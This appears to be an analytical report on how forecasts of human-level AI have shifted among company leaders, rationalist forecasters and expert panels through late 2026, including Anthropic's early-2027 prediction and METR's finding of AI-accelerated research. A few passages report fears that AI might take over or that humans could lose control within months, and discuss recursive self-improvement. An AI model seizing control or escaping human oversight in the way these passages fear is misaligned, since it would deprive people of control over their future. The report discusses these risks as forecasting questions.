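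Ford named a probability and asked each person for the date by which human-level AI would be that likely. A weakness of the question is that each person could decide what "human-level" meant. Without Brooks's answer of 2200, the average falls to about 2093. Without the three earliest answers as well (2029, 2036 and 2038), the average for the other fourteen people is about 2106.

Ford's average falls between the 2016 AI Impacts survey's dates of 2061 for every task and 2136 for every occupation. So in 2018 the field's most prominent people apparently didn't expect AI to match human workers any sooner than ordinary researchers did. The very near dates now associated with company leaders came later.

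### Dates that moved

Hassabis gave the clearest forecast. In June 2025 he put the chance of reaching AGI within five to ten years at perhaps 50%, according to *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü*, the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's account of an interview. He defined AGI as a system with all of people's cognitive abilities. The forecast is nearly complete, although it leaves open whether his median was 2030 or 2035.

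Hassabis was still saying in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, as Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) recounts, and he said so again at Davos in January 2026. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes him saying at Davos that AGI would have to come up with a theory like general relativity, create a new genre of art, and match what athletes can do with their bodies. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that getting there would probably take one or two more big innovations, such as a way for AI to keep learning after its training.

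A few months later, at Stanford, he said "like 2030 plus or minus a year". In October 2026 he told the Wall Street Journal's magazine that AGI was two to three years away, which means 2028 or 2029, and added, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." The middle of his range had moved from about 2033 to about 2029 in ten months.

It is harder to tell how much his view of AI changed. Free Press Journal's *It's Soon* (2026) gives his previous estimate as three to five years, though other outlets had reported longer ones. The same article describes AGI in terms of cognition alone, without the physical skill he had required in January. If he has dropped robots from the definition, that alone would make his date earlier, even with no change in his view of progress. He also proposes an "Einstein test", but reports of it differ. In Free Press Journal's version, the AI learns only what people knew by 1911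 and must then derive general relativity. In Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), the cut-off is 1901 and the target is Einstein's work of 1905.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has moved his dates much less. In January 2025 he expected AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. A year later, in the interview *We are near the end of the exponential*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was 90% confident of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to three years. Together, these forecasts put his median at around the start of 2029 at the latest and leave about 40% for the seven years after that. His remaining doubt was mostly about work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel or making a fundamental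 scientific discovery.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in early 2025 that AGI would "probably get developed" before Donald Trump's presidential term ends in January 2029. He gave a date and a rough probability but didn't define AGI. Kantrowitz, in a question to Hassabis at Davos, said that by the end of the year Altman was calling AGI underdefined and wishing everybody would agree it had already gone by. A forecast of AGI can't be proved wrong if the forecaster can later declare that it has happened. OpenAI's target of automated AI research by March 2028 is easier to check, but as Redwood Research points out, the company presented it as an internal goal, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the dates could be quite wrong.

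Elon Musk is the only one of these people to claim certainty. In late 2024 he gave a "100%" chance that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. He also predicted AI smarter than any single person by the end of 2025.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make today's systems possible, told The New York Times as he left Google in May 2023 that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Within days, his estimate was 5 to 20 years, though he gave it without much confidence.

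| Speaker | When | Milestone | Date given | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2018 | Human-level AI, undefined | 2029 | At least 50% |
| Brooks | 2018 | Human-level AI, undefined | 2200 | At least 50% |
| Hinton | May 2023 | AI smarter than people | 2028–2043 | None |
| Musk | Late 2024 | AI smarter than all humans combined | 2030 | "100%" |
| Altman | Early 2025 | AGI, undefined | By January 2029 | "Probably" |
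| Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI", defined at length | Late 2026 or early 2027 | None |
| Hassabis | June 2025 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 2030–2035 | Perhaps 50% |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | The same, plus physical skill | 2031–2036 | None |
| Amodei | Early 2026 | "Country of geniuses in a data center" | 2027–2029 | About 50% |
| Amodei | Early 2026 | The same | By about 2036 | 90% |
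| Hassabis | Mid-2026 | AGI | 2029–2031 | None |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 | None |

### Those who expect it later, or by another route

Some prominent people reject the current method without predicting when a better one will arrive. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks large language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. He still held that view in September 2026, according to the French magazine Alliancy. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he disagreed. He thinks the only open question is whether such models will be the whole of an AGI system or one key component.

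Others do give dates, and these are no longer very distant. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said on Patel's podcast in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, which people found sobering. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, is sure only that AGI will not come this decade. He endorses Hassabis's January estimate of five to ten years, which the people Ford interviewed would have considered very optimistic. Brooks is the only technologist cited here who named a year more than a century away.

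### Anthropic's early-2027 prediction

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government when it expected powerful AI to arrive. On its website, it wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", which is now months away. Such a system would have a Nobel-level intellect and could use a computer in every way a person can. It could also work on a problem for days or weeks without help, and run laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

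The company attached no probability, and the claim is weaker in its other documents. In the formal submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which states a possibility rather than an expectation and drops the word "early". The website cites Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he allowed that powerful AI might take much longer. Yet Anthropic also stated flatly in the submission that powerful AI will be built under the current administration, whose term ends in January 2029. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's analysis in late 2025, thought this implied a probability of something like 80% by then. He assumed that Anthropic meant about 50% for early 2027.

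Greenblatt himself put it at about 6%. To stop either side from reinterpreting the prediction later, he listed what powerful AI would have to be able to do:

- carry out AI research with practically no human help, at least as fast as people do now;
- do practically all the remote research work of most companies or laboratories in most scientific fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

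If AI obviously can't do these things at the start of July 2027, he will regard the prediction as false.

He then asked what 2026 would have to look like for the prediction to come true. He took the month-by-month story in *AI 2027*, compressed its timeline to about 60% of its original length, and worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. On this schedule, AI speeds up a company's research engineers by 1.8 times in March 2026, almost 3 times in June and about 5 times in September. By September it can usually finish tasks that would take a decent engineer many months. It replaces research engineers in December and AI researchers in February 2027.

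The existing trend suggested much slower progress. Greenblatt extrapolated the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at benchmark tasks that take a person 16 hours. For real work inside an AI company, he guessed the figure was about half that, or roughly a working day, whereas the schedule required months. He also expected the final gains to be slow, because AI has often taken more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating all of them, and making engineers ten times faster might make AI progress only about 70% faster.

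The objection he took most seriously was that his trend was too short to trust. In eighteen months, AI had gone from barely doing any software engineering by itself to doing it decently, so it might well replace engineers within another eighteen. He conceded that this made him less certain. But he thought powerful AI would probably not arrive by early 2027 even if AI replaced engineers by the end of 2026, because the two could be years apart.

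So far in 2026, AI progress has been faster than Greenblatt expected but slower than the prediction required. He had guessed that AI would be speeding up engineers by 1.75 times in December. Kokotajlo's estimate of coding uplift was already about 2 times in August, though the two measures differ slightly and both are judgements. The schedule required about 5 times in September. Greenblatt had said beforehand that if this happened, he would bring his own dates forward and Anthropic should probably push its dates back.

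Amodei has not explicitly withdrawn the prediction, but he has loosened it. In the interview with Patel he still named 2026 or perhaps 2027, but called this a hunch and said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted by Lockwood, he similarly wrote that the point at which AI builds its own successor "may be only 1–2 years away".

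The newest evidence is Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote that today's AI cannot yet build its successor without people but may be able to soon. Building a successor without people is the first item on Greenblatt's list, so by Amodei's own account the prediction had not come true by then. Anthropic has also postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and may delay it further. Any such model would have to be trained and shown to be capable enough within a few months to meet even the July deadline.

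Outsiders gave somewhat later dates at the time. On 19 November Zvi, in *AI #195*, thought that AI capable of all remote work might or might not arrive within a year if nobody slowed down. Two weeks earlier, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. That is fast, but Greenblatt's schedule had AI taking over research engineering entirely by December.

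The prediction will therefore very probably fail. The delay could excuse a miss of about six weeks, but not of a year. Still, as Greenblatt points out, a 50% forecast should fail half the time. And if powerful AI arrived in 2028, Anthropic's forecast would have been far closer than those of the researchers who answered the 2023 survey.

### Do leaders name near dates to raise money?

AI companies need enormous sums for computing, and investors are more likely to provide them if they expect the product to be able to do everyone's job soon. Hassabis came close to accusing others of this motive when Kantrowitz asked him about Altman's wish to declare AGI passed. He replied that AGI should not become "a marketing term". Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, eleven days before Amodei's essay about AI that builds its own successors.

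Leaders who sound worried also face a version of the charge, which is that alarming dates lead to strict rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made this argument about Amodei's latest proposals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that people accuse him of hype and of trying to capture the regulators. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, dismisses the accusation and thinks Amodei feels a duty to describe what is coming, but outsiders can't check that judgement of his character.

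Amodei's purchases are one test of whether he believes his forecast. Patel asked why, if a "country of geniuses" was one to three years off, Anthropic wasn't ordering as much computing power as it could get. Amodei answered that a company has to order data centres a year or two ahead. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, to around $10 billion, and if that continued it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But if he ordered enough computing power for $1 trillion in revenue and only $800 billion came in, the company would go bankrupt. He was fairly sure of the technology but much less sure how quickly customers would pay for it. Patel thought Amodei sounded as if he privately expected a longer wait. His caution does fit a longer timeline, but it also fits his stated one, since ordering that much would risk the whole company on a 50/50 hunch.

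A stronger reply is that some of the nearest dates come from people with little or nothing to sell. NDTV reports that Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. He gave no probability. Jacob Coxon, who warned about extinction when he resigned from Anthropic, has pledged to give away his shares. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met.

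Several of the people who predict near dates are asking the industry to slow down, which suggests they aren't predicting those dates to attract investors. Christiano, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI's board, expects much faster progress within a year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that companies should probably slow down now. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, goes further and wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible.

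Amodei's call for a slower pace is harder to interpret. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes AI as overtaking people "in domain after domain" and calls for limits on its speed, but rejects a pause. Anthropic has given up at least six weeks in a race where, by his account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it was moving twice as fast as the year before. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes Anthropic's strategy as racing to superintelligence to set an example on safety, and doubts that the example is good enough to justify the race.

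These cases rule out the claim that near dates are only sales talk, but they don't show that the dates are right. Most people who resign over the dangers of AI already thought it was close. Speakers can also have non-financial reasons to name an early year, such as wanting governments, economists and the public to take AI more seriously. Hassabis has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language for that purpose, according to Tom's Guide.

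Leaders also defend their dates by pointing to results that outsiders haven't seen. Amodei told Patel that some of Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote any code, and estimated that coding models were making the company 15–20% faster overall, up from perhaps 5% six months before. Patel answered with a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but got about 20% less done. Amodei insisted that a company under Anthropic's commercial pressure could not fool itself like that. This seems too confident, because the developers in the study presumably didn't mean to fool themselves either.

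If Anthropic's early date came from unpublished results, most people who see those results should share it. Greenblatt knew of only two people at the company who did, Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark, although he thought many of their colleagues expected powerful AI only somewhat later. So inside knowledge may explain why people at AI companies lean towards early dates, but it doesn't explain Anthropic's date of early 2027.

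Not everyone who sells AI talks it up. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, has called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd", and Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, has described the excitement about AGI as "hypnosis". Benioff could have a commercial motive, since AGI might replace the software he sells, but one can find a motive for almost any date. Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Hassabis also runs, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, the same month he began to give 2030 as his date. He may have had the investors in mind, or he may have been impressed by that spring's AI agents, and the timing fits both explanations equally well.

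## How rationalist forecasters' dates have moved

Before ChatGPT came out, three of the best-known rationalist forecasters gave dates decades later than the ones people now associate with their community. Kokotajlo's median for AGI in 2018 was about 2070. Cotra's 2020 model put transformative AI at 2050, and Lifland's median in 2021 was about 2060.

So these three didn't start out convinced that machines would match people within a few years. They may not be typical of the community, since people whose dates hardly moved have less reason to write up the history.

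### Two records in detail

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, mostly defined as Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The last row for each man adds the change the project announced in April, when both medians moved about a year and a half earlier.

| Forecaster | When | Median | Stated reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2018 | About 2070 | First number on record |
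| | Early 2020 | About 2050 | None |
| | November 2020 | 2030 | None |
| | August 2021 | 2029 | None |
| | December 2022 | 2027 | None, but he had joined OpenAI that year |
| | February 2025 | 2028 | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between benchmarks and real work; a slowdown in the gains from basic training |
| | August 2025 | End of 2029 | A conversation with Greenblatt |
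| | November 2025 | 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
| | January 2026 | December 2030 | None |
| | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Faster progress in AI coding than expected |
| Lifland | 2021 | About 2060 | First number on record |
| | July 2022 | About 2050 | AI did far better than he had forecast on two tests, MATH and MMLU |
| | January 2024 | 2038 | Probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4 |
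| | Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly, time spent with people who had earlier dates |
| | December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the group's model; high scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills |
| | April 2025 | 2031 | The model's two finished versions, which put superhuman coding in 2027 and 2028 |
| | July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; evidence that AI slowed some programmers down |
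| | November 2025 | 2035 | First results from a new model |
| | January 2026 | January 2035 | Adjustments to the new model's output |
| | April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in AI coding than expected |

The two biggest drops in Kokotajlo's record, of twenty years each, are the least certain. He didn't state a median in 2018 or early 2020. He had entered a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 on Metaculus and later raised it to 40%, and Lifland roughly estimated the medians those numbers might imply. The November 2020 figure is for a different event, a "point of no return", which could come before AGI, so the change of milestone may explain part of the fall from 2050 to 2030. The record is much more certain from August 2021 onwards, because Kokotajlo usually stated a median explicitly.

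In 2021 Lifland roughly shared the view of Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who wrote about AI, that transformative AI had a bit more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Lifland's median then moved earlier five times in a row, by a total of 29 years, before moving later in the summer of 2025.

Cotra moved in the same direction, from 2050 to 2040. Scott Alexander later wrote, in a passage quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that her 2020 model was close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy. But she assumed that better algorithms would make AI training about 30% more efficient each year, when the true figure was more like 200%. The low estimate, which came mainly from one paper about progress on one task, made the model's forecast much too late.

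These three records are not independent evidence. Lifland thinks Cotra's revision may have contributed to his own move to 2038, and he moved again after spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. Kokotajlo moved to 2028 because of an argument Lifland had helped develop, and to the end of 2029 after talking to Greenblatt. In August 2026 he was still partly deferring to both of them on how fast AI's usefulness to programmers was growing. Learning from informed friends is sensible, but when they all move at once, outsiders should treat it as much weaker evidence than if each had moved independently.

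### How newspapers turned 2027 into 2034

Both men's dates moved later during 2025, and the press reported the change in January 2026. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon", 2026), based on a story in The Guardian, reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now put superintelligence at 2034. The article mentioned that 2027 had been the "most likely" date and that some of the authors had expected it later, but still compared 2027 with the new forecast.

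Such a comparison can show a delay where there was none. The imaginary forecaster with a mode of 2030 and a median of 2044 would appear to have pushed her date back 14 years, although she had not changed her mind.

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028. By the following January it was December 2030, about two and a half years later. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to the start of 2035 over the same period. Treating 2027 and 2034 as the old and new dates overstates the delay, at seven years, and confuses AGI with superintelligence.

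The group deserves some of the blame. The AI Futures Project concedes that it had not reported its old medians very prominently, and a scenario named after a year sounds like a prediction for that year. Alexander, who did much of the writing, had subtitled his announcement, *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But Kokotajlo and colleagues did not add a note to the scenario itself until November 2025, explaining that 2027 was only the most likely year.

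*AI 2027* used 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median when the writing began in early 2024, Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). His median had moved later by the time it was published, but shifting the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, and all the authors still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, so they kept the date.

### The three updates of 2026

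The later dates in January had come with a new model. According to the AI Futures Project, its forecast for the full automation of coding was about three to five years later than that of the model behind *AI 2027*. This was in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less in the years before it could do all the coding.

In April the forecasts began moving earlier again. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason was that METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task AI can complete, were growing faster. Both men had thought this length was doubling every five and a half months. Kokotajlo now thought it was doubling every four months, and Lifland every four and a half.

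Kokotajlo also lowered his requirements for an Automated Coder. He had thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year after seeing Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February. He based this judgement on being impressed by the model, and no measurement could have established that one year was the right threshold rather than three.

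The AI Futures Project also gave a little weight to opinion inside the AI companies. Some company researchers it respected expected automated AI research even sooner than it did and were sticking to their predictions, although many others disagreed. The project reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt one would arrive by then, so the fact that some did expect it must count slightly in favour of that date.

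The group thought little had changed by August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland, each about half a year earlier than in April. That shift may partly reflect the group's switch to assuming no deliberate slowdown. Brendan Halstead, giving his own forecast for the first time, said January 2029.

Kokotajlo did become more confident. The group had estimated the date in three ways (from time horizons, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue), and with his inputs all three gave nearly the same answer, which he took as some reason to trust it. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed what they already believed. They tried to choose their numbers before looking at the results, though Lifland had seen the results of a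 simplified model before choosing some of his.

In 2025 the model's date for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was December 2028. Lifland said 2030, to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth, so he again chose a later date than the model's, though by a smaller margin. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

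Less than three months later, on 10 November, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed AI down substantially. Their estimates of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

Kokotajlo moved his date by a year or two, since in August he had already given a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland moved his median by about three years, from about 2030. The authors still disagree about the next milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, for which the median falls in 2027 for anyone at 65% and later for anyone at 35%.

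METR's investigation of Anthropic moved the dates most. From it, the group estimated that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it had historically been. In December 2025, the group had moved its dates later, largely because it thought AI wouldn't speed up research very much before it could do all the coding. In November 2026, it moved them earlier again, largely because it concluded that AI was already speeding up research considerably.

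The authors published in a hurry because they considered the matter urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Their simple extrapolations of different trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

### Who moved in November, and who didn't

According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's findings surprised both Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, and METR's own staff, who hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with less and less human help.) Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its own safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

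Christiano said in an interview with Patel that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. Lifland was also very worried that people could lose control of their future within 3 to 12 months. Both were describing what they feared could happen, without giving a probability, so these aren't medians and shouldn't be listed with 2027.

Zvi made only a small change. He thought the direction was right but that the companies had been reporting much the same thing for months. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its published assessment of Claude Opus 5.5. He argued that anyone who needed a major revision in November had made a mistake earlier. He also worried that some people were now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

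The complaint is fair, but although he says he saw the acceleration coming, he now gives a later date than the AI Futures Project, which he criticizes. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed down and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. His disagreement with the project is therefore fairly small, perhaps a matter of months, and he thinks anyone who rules out superintelligence in 2027 is clearly wrong.

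Karthik Tadepalli moved in the opposite direction. He had written an explanation that largely supported the findings of METR's report on how far AI speeds up AI research. But on 22 November, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) wrote that he had grown steadily less comfortable with that position and that people were changing their views too quickly. By "superintelligence" he means Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a lower bar than the term usually implies. He points out that most people with late dates don't dispute that AI research can be automated. They doubt that an AI that excels at AI research could quickly produce AI that excels at everything else, because that may require data from fields where data is slow to collect, and METR's report contains no evidence about that.

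This objection weakens the 35–65% estimate more than the date for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Someone could accept 2027 for the automated researcher and still expect AI that matches top experts in every field to take much longer. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic's extra computing power for experiments caused some of the acceleration. If so, the automated researcher may be further off too, because AI would account for less of the acceleration.

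Naam hasn't changed his dates either, and thinks the forecasters are looking at the wrong data. Inside OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. But METR's report is about Anthropic, and Naam has little or no data from that company, which hasn't published comparable figures. He and the AI Futures Project could both be right about the companies they have data on.

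### Were the revisions predictable?

A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* asked how volatile the forecasters' estimates were, and whether a big swing would be visible well in advance or could happen suddenly. By November 2026, it was clear that one could happen in under three months. Although a swing that fast looks bad, forecasters are at fault for changing their minds only if somebody could have predicted the change.

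The reason is a basic rule of probability. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 50% chance, and next month she will see a test result that moves her to either 70% or 30%. If she thinks the good result has a three-in-four chance, then on average she expects to be at ¾ × 70% + ¼ × 30% = 60% next month. In that case she should say 60% today. In general, for any event A and any piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up,

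P(A) = P(E) × P(A | E) + P(not E) × P(A | not E),

so the probability she holds now has to equal the average of the ones she expects to hold later. She can expect to change her mind, but she can't expect to change it in a particular direction.

Medians don't follow this rule exactly, which matters when judging forecasters who keep pushing their dates back. The forecaster at the start of this report had a median of 2044 at the beginning of 2027. If four years pass without the milestone and she learns nothing else, she has to spread her remaining probability over the remaining years. Her median then moves to 2052, a predictable delay that is consistent with her original forecast. Some of Kokotajlo's delays in 2025 were probably of this kind, because his median was 2027 and that year was getting close. But too little time had passed for this effect to explain most of the move from 2027 to the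 end of 2030.

Long runs of revisions in one direction are more suspicious. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. Kokotajlo's moved earlier four times between 2018 and 2022, then later four times in the year to January 2026. After the second or third move in such a run, an observer could reasonably have bet on another, which suggests that each revision was too small for the evidence the forecasters had. Lifland's old habit of discounting early dates from people in AI safety would have had this effect.

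The evidence for that is thin, though. If earlier and later moves were equally likely, five in a row in the same direction would happen one time in sixteen. The forecasters also chose when to state a new median, and one long surprise, such as the success of language models, can produce several moves in the same direction.

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 at the start of 2025, moved to the end of 2030, and by November 2026 had moved most of the way back to 2027. The move to a later date suggests good faith, because someone who only wanted to frighten people would hardly have added more than three years, but on present evidence it was a mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that most forecasters, himself included, expected slower progress than AI made over the 18 months to October 2026. The AI Futures Project was moving its dates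 later during much of that time.

November's jump was also so large that Lifland should have thought it unlikely in August. His August forecast for the Automated Coder (10% by June 2027, 50% by January 2030) suggests about 15% or 20% by the end of 2027. His probability for a Superhuman AI Researcher by then must have been lower, perhaps 15%, since it has to do everything an Automated Coder does and more. By November it was above 50%. Someone at 15% can't consistently think there is more than a 30% chance of ever reaching 50%, because a 30% chance of later being at 50% already accounts for the whole 15%. The chance of getting there within three months should have been far smaller.

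The model did no better. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, which implied the fastest progress, it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The August forecasts were probably too narrow, despite the allowances Lifland and Halstead had made for unknown errors, though one surprise of that size could be bad luck.

The November forecasts could be too narrow as well. They depend heavily on one report, and METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of as little as 1.3 or as much as 3. Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about why their model had been so wrong, so they can't yet know whether they have fixed it. Their dates came forward by three years in three months and could move back just as quickly, so they are a good deal less certain than "2027" sounds.

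## The same question put to different groups

The Forecasting Research Institute panel's 2050 and the AI Futures Project's 2027 are forecasts for different kinds of AI, made half a year apart, so the 23-year gap may not be due to the kind of people in each group. The definition and the timing can each move a forecast by years. AI Impacts' respondents put "every occupation" 56 years after "every task", and Lifland moved his own median by about three years in three months.

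Asking technologists and rationalist forecasters the same question in the same week would show how much the answer depends on who is asked. No study seems to have done this, but a few come close.

### A tournament in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) over four months of 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered forecasting questions about global catastrophes, including some about when advanced AI would arrive. The experts included specialists in nuclear weapons and biological threats as well as AI. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the answers of all the experts together and of the AI specialists separately.

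The forecasters discussed the questions in teams, revised their numbers and explained their reasoning, and the Institute gave prizes for good explanations. It couldn't wait until 2060 to reward accuracy, so for distant questions it used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. In theory, if you expect the others to think carefully, your best strategy is to work out the truth. A drawback is that the method also rewards people for staying close to the consensus.

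The main question was when a single AI system would be able to do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test against questioners trying to catch it out;
- answer questions well across many fields;
- solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play.

The median superforecaster gave this a 50% chance by 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The median expert said 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097. The AI specialists also said 2046, but only nine of them answered. Everyone answered the same question under the same rules by the same deadline, 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The 14-year gap between superforecasters and experts therefore reflects differences between the two groups, apart from chance in who took part.

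A second comparison from the same day shows a bigger difference. Metaculus users gave 2028 for an AGI question whose criteria were easier to meet than the tournament's, and 2040 for one whose criteria were harder. They would presumably have given a date between those two for the tournament's question, 20 to 32 years earlier than the superforecasters did.

The tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030, about 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. Experts gave 3%, 46% and 85%. The five AI specialists who answered gave 9% by 2030, and their estimates for the later dates were close to those of the other experts. Bostrom would be 127 in 2100, so forecasters presumably ignored whether he would still be alive.

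A follow-up survey that the Institute ran over the next few months, without rewards or teamwork, makes these answers look less reliable. The median superforecaster gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070, less than the 21% for Bostrom affirming it by 2050. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation, which may have sounded more demanding. But the superforecasters also gave inconsistent answers to nearly identical questions. About 26% thought AGI at least 50% likely by 2070, yet 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, or by 2072.

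The AI specialists did worse on a question about economic growth. Their median answers gave the world economy a 15% chance of growing by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 5% chance of doing so by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second number should be at least as high as the first. Medians can come from different people, but that seems unlikely to explain a threefold difference. The 14-year gap between superforecasters and experts is therefore a real difference in their answers to one question, but a different question might have produced a different gap.

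### LEAP in spring 2026

The Institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed the same people repeatedly since June 2025. According to its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, the panel has over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. About a quarter of the experts from the AI industry work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

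The 2050 date comes from the eighth survey, or "wave", which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey used the Institute's strict definition of AGI, a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals in every desk job at a limited cost, with professionals' performance in 2025 as the standard.

Panelists forecast whether and when most of the panel would agree that this system existed, rather than when it would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median superforecaster and the median expert both gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming that happened, superforecasters gave a 50% chance of agreement by 2047. Experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050.

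Under this wording, panelists have to forecast opinion as well as technology. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks half the panel will spend five years finding tasks it can't do, should answer 2045. A panel could also be so impressed by a system that it declares it AGI too early. The Institute plans to run LEAP only through 2028, so most answers concern a vote that will probably never take place. Panelists may well have ignored the voting and just estimated when AGI will arrive.

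In 2022 the superforecasters' date was 14 years later than the experts', and in 2026 it was three years earlier. Part of the reversal may come from a change in the experts, because LEAP has economists where the tournament had specialists in catastrophes. But the superforecasters' own date also moved, from 2060 to 2047, even though LEAP's AGI is surely harder to build than a machine that passes the tournament's four tests.

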